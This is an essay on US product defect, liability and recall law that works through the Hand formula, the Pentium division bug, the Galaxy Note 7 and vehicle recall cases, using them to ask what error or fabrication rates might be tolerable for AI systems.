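# Product defect and recall law as a way to set tolerable error rates for AI

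## How product law judges whether something fails too often

Product liability law requires the maker or seller of a product to pay for injuries the product causes. Product safety regulation lets a public agency make a company warn buyers about its goods, repair them or take them back. No production line turns out perfect goods forever, and some useful products, such as knives, are dangerous even when perfectly made. Courts and regulators therefore cannot forbid all failure, and have had to work out which failures a maker must answer for and how much failure is too much.

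Generative AI raises a similar question about fabrications, often called hallucinations, which are false statements that a system presents as fact, such as a citation to a court decision that never existed. *Law Proofing the Future* (Dickinson, 2026) argues that general-purpose law, such as tort (the law of civil wrongs, which covers product liability), is as ready for AI as it was for earlier technologies. This view is contested, partly because American courts have mostly kept software and published information outside product liability. It is also hard to assess without knowing how the older rules work, and they are less uniform than the term "product liability" suggests.

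### Three kinds of defect

In United States product law, almost everything depends on whether a product has a "defect", meaning a fault that the law treats as making it unacceptably unsafe. The standard classification comes from the *Restatement of the Law Third, Torts*, whose product liability volume appeared in 1998. It divides defects into manufacturing defects, design defects, and inadequate instructions or warnings. The American Law Institute, a private body of judges, lawyers and scholars, publishes Restatements as summaries of legal rules, which bind nobody until a court adopts them.

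The Consumer Product Safety Commission (2019), the federal agency responsible for household goods, gives an example of each kind of defect in its regulations. An electric appliance has a manufacturing defect if a factory error lets its casing carry full line voltage. A kite made of electrically conductive material has a design defect because even a kite made exactly as planned can electrocute a person on the ground if it tangles in a power line. A power tool sold without adequate instructions and safety warnings is defective even if nobody has yet reported an injury. The Commission wrote these examples to interpret its own statute, not to govern private lawsuits, but they fit the Restatement's categories well.

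A manufacturing defect is the easiest kind of defect to identify, because the maker's own specifications supply the standard. The Texas case *Ford v. Ledesma*, reprinted in CALI's torts casebook chapter *Product Liability Based on Dangerous or Defective Condition*, depended on that standard. Tiburicio Ledesma's new Ford pickup had covered about 4,100 miles when it hit two parked cars. Ledesma said the rear axle had come loose and caused the crash, while Ford said the crash tore the axle loose. A jury sided with Ledesma by 11 to 1 and awarded $215,380. In 2007 the Texas Supreme Court ordered a new trial because the trial judge had asked the jurors only whether the truck was unreasonably dangerous, not whether it departed from Ford's specifications. The court added that under Texas law a product failure alone does not generally prove a defect.

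In a design defect case, jurors cannot compare the faulty unit with others from the same product line, because every unit has the same flaw (Clune 2024, *The Contemporary Case for Consumer Expectations*).

### From negligence to strict liability and partway back

For most of the nineteenth century, an injured person could sue a manufacturer only if the two had a contract. New York courts dropped that requirement in 1916, but victims still had to prove negligence, meaning that the maker had failed to take reasonable care. The evidence for that was usually in the maker's own files.

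In 1944, Justice Roger Traynor of the California Supreme Court argued in a separate opinion in a case against a Coca-Cola bottler that manufacturers should pay for harm from defective goods whether or not anyone can show carelessness. His reason was that manufacturers are better placed than their customers to anticipate and remove hazards. The full court accepted this in 1963. Two years later the American Law Institute put the idea into section 402A of its Second Restatement, and almost every state adopted it within a few years. Section 402A makes a commercial seller liable for physical harm from a product "in a defective condition unreasonably dangerous to the user", even where the seller "has exercised all possible care". This is called strict liability, but the injured person must still prove that the product was defective and that the defect caused the harm.

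Strict liability still applies in full to manufacturing defects. It is simple to apply because a jury can recognise a departure from the blueprint without deciding whether anybody behaved reasonably. The Third Restatement's official comments add another justification, which is that manufacturers choose how much to spend on quality control knowing that a predictable number of flawed units will get through, so the resulting injuries are partly a matter of choice. Liability does not depend on the failure rate. If one bottle in ten million bursts, the bottler must pay the person it cuts, even if its inspection record is superb. The rule also does not stop the bottler from continuing at that rate and treating the claims as a cost of business.

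In design cases, by contrast, many courts kept the language of strict liability but applied a test close to negligence. Twerski and Henderson (2009), in *Manufacturers' Liability for Defective Product Designs*, trace this to timing. Hardly any ordinary design cases reached juries in the 1960s and early 1970s, so nobody had to decide what strict liability for a deliberate design choice would mean. When such cases arrived in numbers, many courts found that they could not call a design defective without asking whether a reasonable manufacturer would have chosen differently.

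Aaron Twerski and James Henderson were the Third Restatement's reporters, the scholars who draft the text. By their own account, they wrote the standard formula for negligence into the design rule but left the word "negligence" to the comments, partly because they did not want to go down as "the guys who tried to kill strict products liability". Under section 2(b), a design is defective when a reasonable alternative design could have reduced or avoided the foreseeable risks and its omission makes the product "not reasonably safe". Section 2(c) applies the same test to warnings, with reasonable instructions in place of a reasonable design. The move toward negligence was smaller for warnings, because courts had generally treated missing warnings as a form of negligence all along.

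Some courts declined to adopt the Third Restatement, as Pennsylvania's did in *Tincher v. Omega Flex* in 2014. Scholars also disagree about what the earlier text, section 402A, meant. George Priest, a historian of the doctrine, held that its drafters had only manufacturing defects in mind, but Pushaw records that various commentators think he was wrong. Green (2009) concedes in *The Unappreciated Congruity of the Second and Third Torts Restatements on Design Defects* that the Third Restatement is a retreat for anyone who values compensation and the spreading of losses.

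Twerski and Henderson make an exception for designs that malfunction, meaning they fail at the job they plainly exist to do. They regard these failures as equivalent to manufacturing defects and think strict liability suits them. It is not obvious whether an AI's fabrications would fall under this exception. Copies of a program are identical, which points to a design defect and so to a negligence-like inquiry, but a reference tool that invents references is failing at its job in a fairly literal sense.

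### Two tests for a defective design

Courts judge designs by two tests, alone or in combination. Under the consumer-expectations test, a product is defective if it is less safe than ordinary users are entitled to expect. The judge in the Ledesma trial gave an instruction of this type, telling jurors to consider whether the truck was more dangerous than an ordinary user, with the knowledge common to the community, would contemplate. Under the risk-utility test, a design is defective if a reasonable alternative would have reduced risk by enough to outweigh its added cost and any loss of usefulness.

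Critics of the consumer-expectations test call it vague and doubt that ordinary people have any expectations about complicated machinery. Ford made that argument in Nevada after a rollover accident, saying that consumers have no view on the strength-to-weight ratio of a car roof. The Nevada Supreme Court rejected this argument, reasoning that jurors could hear experts, look at the advertising and warnings, and decide whether the roof protected people less well than a reasonable consumer would expect. California uses both tests, but jurors must use the risk-utility test where they could not reach a conclusion without expert testimony.

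Clune surveyed all fifty states and Washington, D.C., and found little agreement. Seven states still use the classic consumer-expectations test. Sixteen jurisdictions use risk-utility and require the injured person to show a reasonable alternative design, and most of the rest use some hybrid. Twerski and Henderson instead see a "rock solid" consensus, because in the overwhelming majority of states a design claim gets to a jury only with plausible proof of a better design. The two accounts differ less in practice, because plaintiffs in even the pure consumer-expectations states almost always offer evidence of an alternative design although they do not have to, according to a later survey by Twerski that Clune cites.

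The choice of test matters when no better design exists. A jury applying the consumer expectations test can find a product defective even if nobody knows how to improve it, provided users reasonably expected more of it, but a jury applying the Third Restatement's version of the risk-utility test generally cannot. Proof that a safer version was technically possible is not enough for the injured side to win. Under the New Jersey Courts' model instructions, jurors must also decide whether the alternative was reasonable in the circumstances and whether its absence left the product not reasonably safe.

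### The Hand formula

The negligence formula that the reporters borrowed comes from a case about a barge. In January 1944 the *Anna C*, loaded with flour, broke loose from a Manhattan pier, drifted into a tanker whose propeller holed her, and sank. Nearby tugs had pumps and could have kept her afloat, but her attendant had left the previous afternoon and nobody was aboard to notice the leak. Judge Learned Hand (1947), in *United States v. Carroll Towing Co*, had to decide whether the barge's owner was partly to blame for leaving her unattended. Hand reduced the issue to three quantities: the probability of an accident, P; the size of the loss if it happens, L; and the burden of taking precautions, B. Failing to take a precaution is negligent when

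B < P × L

that is, when the precaution costs less than the harm it can be expected to prevent. Hand put no figures into the formula. The court simply held that, in a crowded wartime harbour, the owner should have had someone aboard during daylight working hours, and left the owner to bear a third of the losses from the sinking.

Under the formula, the same failure rate can be acceptable or unacceptable, depending on how much harm each failure causes. Suppose a company sells electric kettles, and the thermostat sticks in one of every 10,000 at some point in the kettle's life. A $2 cutoff switch in each kettle would prevent the accident. If a stuck thermostat typically causes a minor scald, with a loss of $5,000, the expected harm per kettle is 1/10,000 × $5,000, or 50 cents. The switch costs more than that, so the formula does not require it. If a stuck thermostat typically causes a house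 fire, with a loss of $300,000, the expected harm is $30 per kettle, and the company must fit the switch.

Turning the formula around gives the break-even rate, B divided by L, above which the company has to act:

| Cost of the switch per kettle | Break-even rate if failure causes a $5,000 scald | Break-even rate if failure causes a $300,000 fire |
|---|---|---|
| $0.20 | 1 in 25,000 | 1 in 1,500,000 |
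| $2 | 1 in 2,500 | 1 in 150,000 |
| $20 | 1 in 250 | 1 in 15,000 |

The tolerable failure rate for the same appliance ranges from one in 250 to one in 1.5 million, depending on what a failure does and what the fix costs. It also depends on how well the fix works. If the $2 switch prevented only half of the fires, the company would not have to install it until the fire rate passed one in 75,000.

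If there is no precaution to put on the left-hand side of the formula, it sets no limit on failures. Courts could instead ask whether a whole type of product does more harm than good. Twerski and Henderson report that American courts have never imposed liability on that basis, although Clune notes that some courts have weighed a product's total costs and benefits when judging its design.

### Liability after the injury, recall before it

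Liability, the subject so far, compensates people after they are injured. A recall is the notice, repair, replacement or withdrawal of a whole class of products because of a risk, whether or not a given unit has failed. If the company in the example has sold a million kettles, about 100 thermostats will stick, and liability will compensate only the people those kettles hurt. Because nobody can tell in advance which thermostats will stick, a recall would cover all million kettles, including the roughly 999,900 whose thermostats would never stick.

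The American test for household goods is whether they present a "substantial product hazard". Under the U.S. Code's *Substantial product hazards*, still in force in November 2026, this includes a defect that creates a substantial risk of injury to the public because of its pattern, the number of defective products sold, the severity of the risk, or some other reason. Any one of these can be enough. Under the Consumer Product Safety Commission's regulations, even one defective product can qualify if the possible injury is serious or likely, whereas a few defective products that could hardly hurt anyone ordinarily do not. Companies must report a suspected hazard immediately and should not wait for an injury. The Commission can then order a company to notify the public and to repair the product, replace it or refund the price, whichever the company chooses.

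These rules contain no percentage. To decide whether a risk amounts to a defect, the Commission weighs the product's usefulness, how obvious the danger is, how many and what kind of people are exposed to it, and several other factors, much as a jury does under the risk-utility test. Under this approach, a knife's sharpness is not a defect, even though it causes injuries, because a knife must be sharp to be useful.

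### Counting failures and setting a limit

Any limit on a failure rate needs a denominator, called exposure, which is the amount of use against which failures are counted, such as miles driven or air bag deployments. The same failures can produce very different rates depending on how exposure is measured. If each kettle boils water 5,000 times in its life, one failure per 10,000 kettles is also one failure per 50 million boils.

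The same goes for a fabrication rate, which is the number of fabrications divided by a stated unit of use, such as answers, factual claims or documents. If a chatbot gives 1,000 answers with ten factual claims in each, and 50 of those answers contain one fabrication each, its rate is 5 percent by answer and 0.5 percent by claim. Both figures are correct, so a company and its critics could each quote the one they prefer.

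Given a rate and a unit, lawmakers, regulators or courts can set the limit in three ways. The first is a fixed number, above which a product is unacceptable whatever the explanation. It is easy to check, but somebody has to choose and defend the number, and the kettle table suggests that a single figure works poorly when the stakes vary. The second is peer comparison, which judges a failure rate against that of similar products or of the human activity replaced. A program that summarises medical records might have to match rival programs, or the clinicians who used to write the summaries. Nobody has to work out an ideal rate, but a product can pass merely because its competitors are just as bad. The third is a judgment of reasonableness, which the Hand formula and the risk-utility test require. It takes account of severity and the cost of a fix, but a manufacturer may not learn where the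 limit was until a jury or an agency has decided that its product crossed it.

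## Two hardware recalls: the Pentium processor and the Galaxy Note 7

In December 1994, in one of the best-known hardware recalls, Intel, the world's largest chip maker, offered to replace the Pentium processor in any owner's computer because the chip very occasionally got a division wrong. No jury or agency had decided that the error rate was too high, and Intel had estimated that a typical user would meet the error once in 27,000 years. In 2016 Samsung recalled the Galaxy Note 7, a phone whose battery could catch fire, through a federal agency, the Consumer Product Safety Commission, after fewer than a hundred reports of overheating in the United States.

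### Five wrong entries in a table

Intel launched the Pentium in 1993 with a faster method of division than its earlier chips. The method resembles the long division taught in school. At each step the chip takes the leading digits of the divisor and of the remainder, looks up the next digit of the answer in a table, multiplies and subtracts. The answer's digits can be negative, so the next step can correct a guess that is slightly too high. Five of the table's 2,048 entries should have held a 2 but held a 0, and later steps could not correct an error that large.

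Intel blamed a faulty script that dropped the entries while copying the table into the chip. In *Intel's $475 million error*, Ken Shirriff (2024) read the table off the silicon under a microscope and found 16 entries missing, 11 of them harmless. Shirriff concluded that Intel had copied the table correctly but had made a mathematical mistake in defining it. In a product liability case, Intel's account suggests a manufacturing defect, and so strict liability, because the chips departed from their intended design. On Shirriff's account the design was wrong, and many courts would have asked whether a reasonable alternative existed. The corrected table was such an alternative, and it needed about a third fewer circuit terms than the faulty one.

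A calculation reaches one of the five bad entries, out of 2,048, only after an improbable run of intermediate results, so about one in 9 billion random divisions goes wrong. The mistake usually appears around the ninth or tenth digit, and occasionally as early as the fourth. It is also repeatable. On a flawed Pentium, dividing 4,195,835 by 3,145,727 and multiplying the result by 3,145,727 always gives 4,195,579, which is 256 too low.

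Intel reportedly ran about 10 billion tests before release without noticing the flaw. If those tests used random numbers, the chance of finding no error was roughly one in three. Further testing exposed the flaw by June 1994. Intel told no customers and planned to correct it in a routine revision of the chip.

Thomas Nicely, a mathematician at Lynchburg College in Virginia, found the flaw independently while adding up the reciprocals of twin primes (pairs of prime numbers that differ by two). He spent four months tracing the wrong results to the processor. Three Pentiums gave the wrong value for 1 divided by 824,633,702,441, while older computers gave the right one. After unsatisfactory replies from Intel, Nicely described the problem in an email on 30 October that soon spread online. CNN reported it on 22 November.

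### Once in 27,000 years or once in 24 days

To estimate how often a user would meet the error, Intel needed the chance of an error per division and the number of divisions a user performs each day. It took the first as one in 9 billion and the second as 1,000:

9,000,000,000 ÷ 1,000 = 9,000,000 days between errors

Nine million days is nearer 24,600 years than the 27,000 that Intel published, though nothing turns on the difference.

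IBM Research (1994) disputed both inputs on 12 December. Real calculations do not use random numbers. A computer that subtracts 1.1 from 4.1, for example, may store a value minutely different from 3, with a pattern of digits that the faulty table handles badly. IBM's researchers supposed that one divisor in 1,000 was dangerous in this way, and that one in 100,000 of the numbers divided by it would then give a wrong answer. Multiplying the two gives one error in 100 million divisions. They also assumed that a spreadsheet performs about 4,700 divisions a second while recalculating, for 15 minutes a day, or 4.2 million divisions daily:

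100,000,000 ÷ 4,200,000 = about 24 days between errors

Swapping the assumptions shows where the disagreement came from.

| Chance of error per division | 1,000 divisions a day (Intel) | 4.2 million divisions a day (IBM) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 9 billion (Intel) | about 24,600 years | just under 6 years |
| 1 in 100 million (IBM) | about 274 years | about 24 days |

The two companies' estimates differ by a factor of about 380,000, mainly because they used different numbers of divisions a day. Those numbers differ by a factor of about 4,200, while the chances of error per division differ by a factor of 90.

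IBM's exposure figure was the weaker of the two. Gwennap (1994), in *How Bad Is the Pentium FPU Bug?*, pointed out that a spreadsheet mostly repeats the same divisions each time it recalculates, and a division that came out right before will come out right again. To reach IBM's figure with fresh calculations, a user would need millions of different numbers every day. Gwennap considered even the error rate of one in 100 million an extreme upper bound, and noted that IBM sold processors that competed with Intel's. Hill's Wall Street Journal report *Computers* (1995) put the number of flawed machines at about 5.5 million. On IBM's assumptions, these machines would together have made more than 200,000 mistakes a day, yet Shirriff thinks that only Nicely noticed the bug in actual use. This counts against IBM's figure, but less than it seems to, because the chip gave no sign that an answer was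 wrong and most users had no reason to check.

Intel's average also hid large differences between users. Gwennap estimated that some engineering programs performed up to 100 million divisions a day and would produce an error about every three months. A mathematician running 9 billion a day would get one daily. Vaughn Pratt, a Stanford computer scientist, estimated the error rate at between one in 40 billion for random numbers and one in a few thousand for especially vulnerable programs. Pratt told Stanford University's news service that Intel had assumed random data, while he and IBM had assumed random programs.

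Comparison with other sources of computer failure favoured Intel. Gwennap cited estimates of 200 years between failures from physical wear in the processor itself and 700 years between failures of a typical computer's memory, and guessed that ordinary Windows programs failed every few days. But most of those failures crash the computer, so the user at least knows that something has gone wrong.

### From proof of need to no questions asked

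Intel based its first policy on its estimate. Customers had to telephone and explain how they used their computers. Those who did heavy mathematical work got a new chip, but had to leave a $400 deposit to make sure they returned the old one. Intel tried to talk everyone else out of a replacement, arguing that changing the processor was more likely to break the computer than the bug was to cause trouble. Callers who kept insisting apparently got a new chip eventually.

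Owners resented having to persuade Intel that they needed a processor that divided correctly. The pressure grew when IBM stopped shipping Pentium computers on 12 December, and eight days later Intel (1994) promised a free replacement to any owner who asked, for the life of the computer. Its chief executive, Andrew Grove, conceded that the old policy had seemed "arrogant and uncaring" to some, but still believed that most people did not need a new chip. No regulator or court had ordered the change or said what error rate was acceptable. Some companies have since withdrawn inaccurate AI features, also without being ordered to.

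Intel's *1994* annual report records a $475 million charge for replacing and writing off the processors. According to Hill, about half of it covered some 1.5 million unsold flawed chips. Microprocessor Report's *Most Significant Bits* (1995) forecast that owners would return about 30 percent of the chips in use, but by April Hill put the total below 10 percent, with companies returning about a quarter of theirs and consumers at most 3 percent. Hill inferred that most owners had accepted Intel's view of the flaw. Convenience probably mattered too, since large companies could have the chips replaced on site, while most consumers had to open the computer themselves or take it to a service centre.

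The Hand formula can be applied to this decision, although no court did so. Gwennap put the cost of a replacement at about $250, including shipping and service. Suppose a computer lasts five years. On Intel's assumptions, its owner has about one chance in 4,900 of meeting an error, so a new chip is worth the money only if a wrong answer costs more than $1.2 million on average. On IBM's assumptions, the owner meets about 76 errors, so the chip is worth replacing if each costs a little over $3. Before the first sale, a correct table would have cost no more than the faulty one, so the formula favours the correct table on either set of assumptions.

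### What the consumer suits added

Buyers sued Intel in at least five states, alleging that between June and November 1994 it kept selling chips it knew were defective while advertising the Pentium's power and reliability. Their claims included fraud, false advertising, breach of warranty, negligence and product liability. A California court approved a settlement in June 1995, so no judge or jury decided whether a processor that errs once in 9 billion divisions is defective.

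Grundfest and Perino (1996), in *The Pentium Papers*, argue that the suits achieved little. The settlement's main term was the replacement offer Intel had already made. The settlement made that offer legally binding, and Intel also agreed to notify owners, supply a program that detected the flaw, and submit claims for financial losses to a form of arbitration. Grundfest and Perino thought market pressure would have produced much the same result, and they questioned the lawyers' fee of about $4.27 million. They were not neutral, because they had worked with large Intel shareholders who opposed related lawsuits. Lieff Cabraser, one of the firms that represented the buyers, is not neutral either. Its *Intel Pentium Processors* values the settlement at about $1 billion, which makes sense only if the lawsuits get credit for replacements that Intel had promised three months before the parties signed.

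### The Galaxy Note 7

Samsung began selling the Note 7 in the United States in August 2016. On 15 September it recalled about a million of the phones. The Commission's *Samsung Recalls Galaxy Note7 Smartphones* (2016) lists 92 reports of overheating batteries, including 26 of burns and 55 of property damage, such as fires in cars and a garage. Owners could choose a refund or a new phone, including a Note 7 with a different battery. Some of the replacement Note 7s also overheated. Samsung stopped production and sales on 10 October and three days later extended the recall to every Note 7 sold or exchanged in the country, about 1.9 million phones (Samsung, 2016).

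By then, according to the Commission's *Samsung Expands Recall of Galaxy Note7 Smartphones Based on Additional Incidents* (2016), Samsung had received 96 reports of overheating, 13 of burns and 47 of property damage. These figures do not fit the earlier ones. The 96 include 23 new reports, which should have brought the total to 115, and the number of burns fell by half. Taking the later count as it stands, the reported rates are:

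- overheating: 96 ÷ 1,900,000, or about 1 in 20,000 phones
- burns: 13 ÷ 1,900,000, or about 1 in 146,000 phones

Nobody had owned the phone for much more than ten weeks, so even these are not lifetime rates. If the batteries had kept failing at the same pace for two years, about one phone in 2,000 would have overheated.

The Consumer Product Safety Act requires companies to report a suspected substantial product hazard, which is judged on factors including the defect's pattern, the number of products sold and the severity of the risk. The Note 7 did badly on all three. Batteries overheated in both the original phones and their replacements, almost two million phones were in circulation, and a phone could catch fire in someone's pocket or bedroom. The number sold matters separately from the failure rate because, at a rate of one in 20,000, a batch of 10,000 phones would probably have produced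 one report or none.

Samsung's recall was formally voluntary, so the Commission did not have to rule that one phone in 20,000 was too many. PBN's *Samsung, U.S. expand phone recall to 1.9M Note 7s* explains that the Commission mostly negotiates recalls with companies and seldom goes to court. Still, Samsung negotiated knowing that the Commission could seek to compel a recall.

### Why a wrong answer and a fire took different routes

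The difference lies in the type of harm rather than its frequency. On Intel's assumptions, a Pentium had about one chance in 129,000 of producing an error over ten weeks, which makes it several times more reliable than the Note 7. On IBM's assumptions, it would have produced about three errors in that time, tens of thousands of times the phone's reported rate of overheating. The chip would have fallen outside the Commission's test at either rate, because the Act is concerned with injury to people and a wrong quotient does not in itself injure anyone. For the same reason, Intel could keep quiet about the flaw for months without breaching the duty to report. A bad division might conceivably have led an engineer to design an unsafe part, but a financial loss was more likely. Under the economic loss rule, tort law generally does not compensate purely financial loss caused by a product.

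Proof was another obstacle for Pentium owners. An owner who lost money would have had to find the wrong answer among millions of right ones and then show that it caused the loss, which Gwennap thought would be difficult. A burned phone is easy to notice, and its owner can complain to the maker.

Intel agreed to replace the chips largely because the bug was easy to demonstrate. Any owner could type the famous division into a spreadsheet and see the wrong result, and Intel could hardly tell that owner the error would not appear for 27,000 years. Intel had also spent heavily on persuading the public that its chips were the best available. Microprocessor Report observed that buyers had come to expect processors, unlike software or cars, to work perfectly. Intel was reasoning much as a court does under the risk-utility test, while its customers applied something closer to the consumer-expectations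 test. Shirriff thinks the replacement was a huge expense for very little gain, but that customers could reasonably expect an accurate processor.

The cost of a remedy has since fallen. Intel could not correct a Pentium after selling it, but its next processor, the Pentium Pro of 1995, could load small corrections each time the computer started. When a flaw can be fixed this way, the $250 remedy cost in the earlier calculation falls to almost nothing, and so does the error rate that a maker could justify leaving uncorrected.

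## Vehicle recalls: how many failures amount to a defect

Intel and Samsung conceded before any court or agency had to decide how often their products could fail. Carmakers have been more willing to contest recalls. The National Traffic and Motor Vehicle Safety Act of 1966 governs vehicle recalls, including those of driving software. It requires a manufacturer that learns of a safety defect to notify owners and, since 1974, to fix the defect for free. If the manufacturer refuses, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) can order a recall. If the manufacturer still refuses, the government has to prove the defect in court.

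The Act defines a defect as "any defect in performance, construction, components, or materials". This definition is circular and contains no failure rate, so judges had to supply the test.

### The Wheels case

From late 1959 General Motors (GM) offered a three-piece wheel as an option on its heavier pickup trucks, and fitted about 810,000 of them to roughly 200,000 trucks. Some broke on the road. After the consumer advocate Ralph Nader reported an accident in 1968, the government opened an investigation, and GM found 53 failures in its own records. GM blamed owners for overloading their trucks, often with camper bodies. It offered free replacements for the roughly 50,000 trucks that carried campers or other special bodies, but would not concede that the wheels on the other 150,000 were defective. In 1970 the government directed GM to tell the remaining owners that their wheels were defective.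 GM refused, and the dispute went to court.

The government submitted sworn statements from 160 owners, who reported 436 broken wheels. A statistician estimated that 707 owners would have sworn to 1,503 broken wheels if officials had contacted every owner known to have reported a failure. That is about one wheel in 540, or one owner in 280 if each had one truck. The estimate covers only owners known to the government, so the true rate may have been higher.

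*United States of America v. General Motors Corporation* (Leventhal, 1975), which lawyers call *Wheels*, still supplies the basic test, under which a part is defective if it has "a significant number of failures in normal operation". The government had argued that a large number of failures proved a defect whatever the cause, and the trial judge agreed. GM had argued that only failures in trucks loaded within its weight limits counted. Leventhal, writing for the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., rejected both positions.

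A "significant" number of failures means only more than a trivial number. The failures need not be a substantial percentage of the parts produced, and the court expected that they normally would not be. Whether a number is significant depends on the part's failure rate, the failure rates of comparable parts, and the part's importance to safe driving. A failure rate that would be tolerable in a car radio could therefore amount to a defect in a wheel. The test combines two of the three kinds of limit described earlier, peer comparison and a judgment of reasonableness, but does not use the third, a fixed number.

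The government does not have to explain why the part fails. For a part that should last as long as the vehicle, such as a wheel, a significant number of failures creates a presumption of a defect. For a part that owners expect to replace, such as a tyre, the government must show that a significant number failed before the normal replacement age or mileage.

"Normal operation" includes misuse that the manufacturer should have expected. This counted against GM, whose lawyer had told officials that "everybody knows that trucks are overloaded on occasion". GM had also encouraged the overloading. A metal plate on each truck gave a maximum loaded weight of 7,500 pounds, although the real limit with these wheels was between 5,500 and 6,700 pounds, and a Chevrolet brochure showed one of the pickups carrying a camper and towing a motorboat. A chatbot company is in a similar position if it tells users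 to check every answer but knows that many of them will not.

A manufacturer avoids a recall if it proves that the failures came from neglect or gross abuse that it could not have foreseen, such as loading one of these trucks to 12,000 pounds. It can also narrow the recall by showing that a part fails only in one distinct kind of use. The court gave the example of police cars, which are used so hard that a part that fails in them might not be defective in family cars.

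The Act protects the public against "unreasonable" risk, and Leventhal found that Congress had chosen that word to allow a commonsense balance between safety and expense. Manufacturers do not have to build vehicles that never fail. Brakes that need new linings and bulbs that burn out are not defective, because making them last forever would be uneconomic, if not impossible.

GM won the appeal, and the court sent the case back for a trial on whether there had been gross abuse. That question was open because some of the government's own witnesses had described very heavy loads, including one that brought a truck's total weight to 9,700 pounds. The court remarked that the government might well win at trial.

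### When a rare failure is an unreasonable risk

A recall requires a second finding, that the defect creates an unreasonable risk of accidents, or of death or injury in an accident. Nobody in *Wheels* disputed that a collapsing wheel creates such a risk. Two years later GM did dispute the risk in *United States v. General Motors Corporation*, usually called *Pitman Arms* after the steering part that broke in some of its Cadillacs. GM admitted the defect but said the part broke only in slow manoeuvres such as parking. The D.C. Circuit majority held that the government should have won without a trial, because a driver whose steering fails has lost control of the car. Leventhal disagreed in part and would have let GM try to show that losing the steering at such speeds was not dangerous.

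The same court went further in a 1977 case about carburettors that could cause engine fires. According to NHTSA's later summary in the Federal Register (2024), the court held that when a danger is severe enough, even a "negligible" number of expected incidents can be unreasonably large. It did not matter that past fires had caused few serious injuries, or that the number was likely to fall.

This rule is stricter than the Hand formula because, as long as some failures are sure to happen, their severity can determine almost by itself whether they amount to a defect.

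### The X-cars: 4,000 complaints and no defect

Even when the danger is severe, the government must prove that the vehicle is at fault. GM's 1980 X-cars, sold under names including Chevrolet Citation and Buick Skylark, drew thousands of complaints that the rear wheels locked too early when drivers braked and made the car spin. The government sued in 1983. The Los Angeles Times' *The Nation* (1988) reports that NHTSA wanted GM to recall all 1.1 million cars in the case and pay a $4 million fine.

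By February 1985 the agency had more than 4,000 complaints that it was prepared to classify as probable cases of the fault. That is about one for every 275 cars, almost the same as the proportion of owners with broken wheels in the earlier case. Twelve drivers testified that their cars had swung round by 80 degrees or more at modest speeds and without especially hard braking. GM's test drivers had reported locking wheels before the car went on sale. The judge nevertheless found for GM after 113 days of trial, and the appeals court upheld the decision in 1988.

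A car can skid even when nothing is wrong with it, whereas a broken wheel is itself a failure. In *United States v. General Motors Corp* (1987), the trial judge, Jackson, explained that a wheel locks whenever the driver brakes too hard for the available grip, even if every part of the brakes is working as intended. The government therefore had to show that X-cars skidded in conditions where a sound car would not have. The drivers sincerely believed this, but they could not judge the state of the road and their tyres well enough to know. More than 80 percent of the reported skids had happened on wet, snowy or icy roads.

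The government also argued that an unusually high number of complaints suggested a fault in the car, since bad roads and bad drivers affect every model. This argument was sensible and might have worked, but the agency had spoiled its own evidence. In January 1983 it gave television networks a film of an X-car spinning out of control, which about 53 million people saw. It did not mention that the car was on a slippery surface, or that the driver had been told not to ease off the brakes or steer out of the skid. *United States v. General Motors Corporation* (Starr, 1988), the appeals decision, records that GM and the agency received more reports of skidding in the next two weeks than in the previous three and a half years. Of the sampled complaints that fitted the alleged fault, 91 percent mentioned the publicity.

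GM recalled some X-cars in 1981 and more after the broadcast. The 611,651 cars with the brake versions still on the road after both recalls had drawn only 124 complaints before the broadcast, or about one for every 4,900 cars. That was slightly below the rate for some older Dodge and Plymouth models whose brakes the agency had investigated without finding a defect.

The two sides tested 302 X-cars, including dozens whose owners had complained, and 528 cars of other models. The X-cars were no more likely than the other cars to lock their rear wheels early, and no test reproduced the skids that owners had described. Jackson called these results, which favored GM, the most convincing evidence in the case.

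They do not quite prove that the cars were sound, because a fault that appears once in several months of driving could easily escape a test programme. GM also relied on statistics showing that X-cars had fewer accidents than several rival models. The agency replied that accidents caused by a rare brake fault would not be noticeable among the far more numerous accidents caused by driver error. Starr thought this objection was substantial but did not decide it. The appeals court also kept its ruling narrow. It said that complaints alone might prove a defect in another case, and that the government never has to give an engineering explanation, although a judge may consider the lack of one.

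AI fabrications can resemble either case. An invented court decision is like a broken wheel, because anyone can check that it does not exist. A misleading summary is often more like a skid, because a vague question or a poor source document may have contributed.

### ARC: seven ruptures among 51 million inflators

An air bag inflator is a metal canister that fills the bag with gas in a crash. ARC Automotive and a licensee, Delphi, made about 51 million of the type at issue between 2000 and June 2018, and 13 carmakers installed them in about 49 million American vehicles. The factories joined the parts by friction welding, spinning one piece against another until the heat fused them. This leaves scraps of metal along the seam. If a scrap blocks the only hole the gas can escape through, the pressure can rise until the canister bursts and throws metal at the people in the car. A weak weld can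 also make the canister burst.

NHTSA counted seven such ruptures in the United States between 2009 and 2023. They injured at least seven people and killed a woman in Michigan. ARC described the ruptures as random manufacturing anomalies. After several of them, carmakers recalled only the batch that the burst inflator came from, but inflators from other batches continued to rupture. In April 2023 the agency demanded a recall of the entire type, and ARC refused. The agency then issued an initial decision that all the inflators were defective, and restated that decision at greater length in August 2024.

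The parties disagreed about how to calculate the rupture rate. ARC and several other companies wanted to divide the seven ruptures by the total number of inflators made. NHTSA divided them by the number that had deployed, which it had to estimate from crash data and revised between its two decisions.

| Exposure | Amount | Rate of rupture |
|---|---|---|
| Inflators made | 51 million | 1 in 7.3 million |
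| Deployments, 2023 estimate | 2.6 million | 1 in 371,000 |
| Deployments, 2024 estimate | 1.35 million | 1 in 193,000 |

The agency was right to calculate the failure rate per deployment. An inflator can burst only when it deploys, and by the 2024 estimate only about 2.6 percent of these inflators had ever deployed. Dividing by all 51 million counts the other 97 percent as successes, although they have never been used. For the same reason, the rate at which a chatbot invents legal citations should be measured as a share of the answers in which it gives citations, not of everything it writes.

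The companies replied that the rate per inflator accounts for both the chance of a crash and the chance of a rupture. That rate doesn't settle whether the inflators are defective, but it is relevant to an owner who wants to know the risk of being hurt, or an official who wants to know how many injuries a recall would prevent. Even for those purposes, the figure of one in 7.3 million is too low for the whole life of an inflator, because many of the cars will be on the road for years to come.

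The rate per deployment is also less exact than it looks. It almost doubled between the two decisions, with no new ruptures, because the agency had cut its estimate of deployments. Because there were only seven ruptures, the true rate could plausibly lie anywhere between about one in 480,000 and one in 94,000, allowing for chance alone.

### Peers, rejects and scrapyard tests

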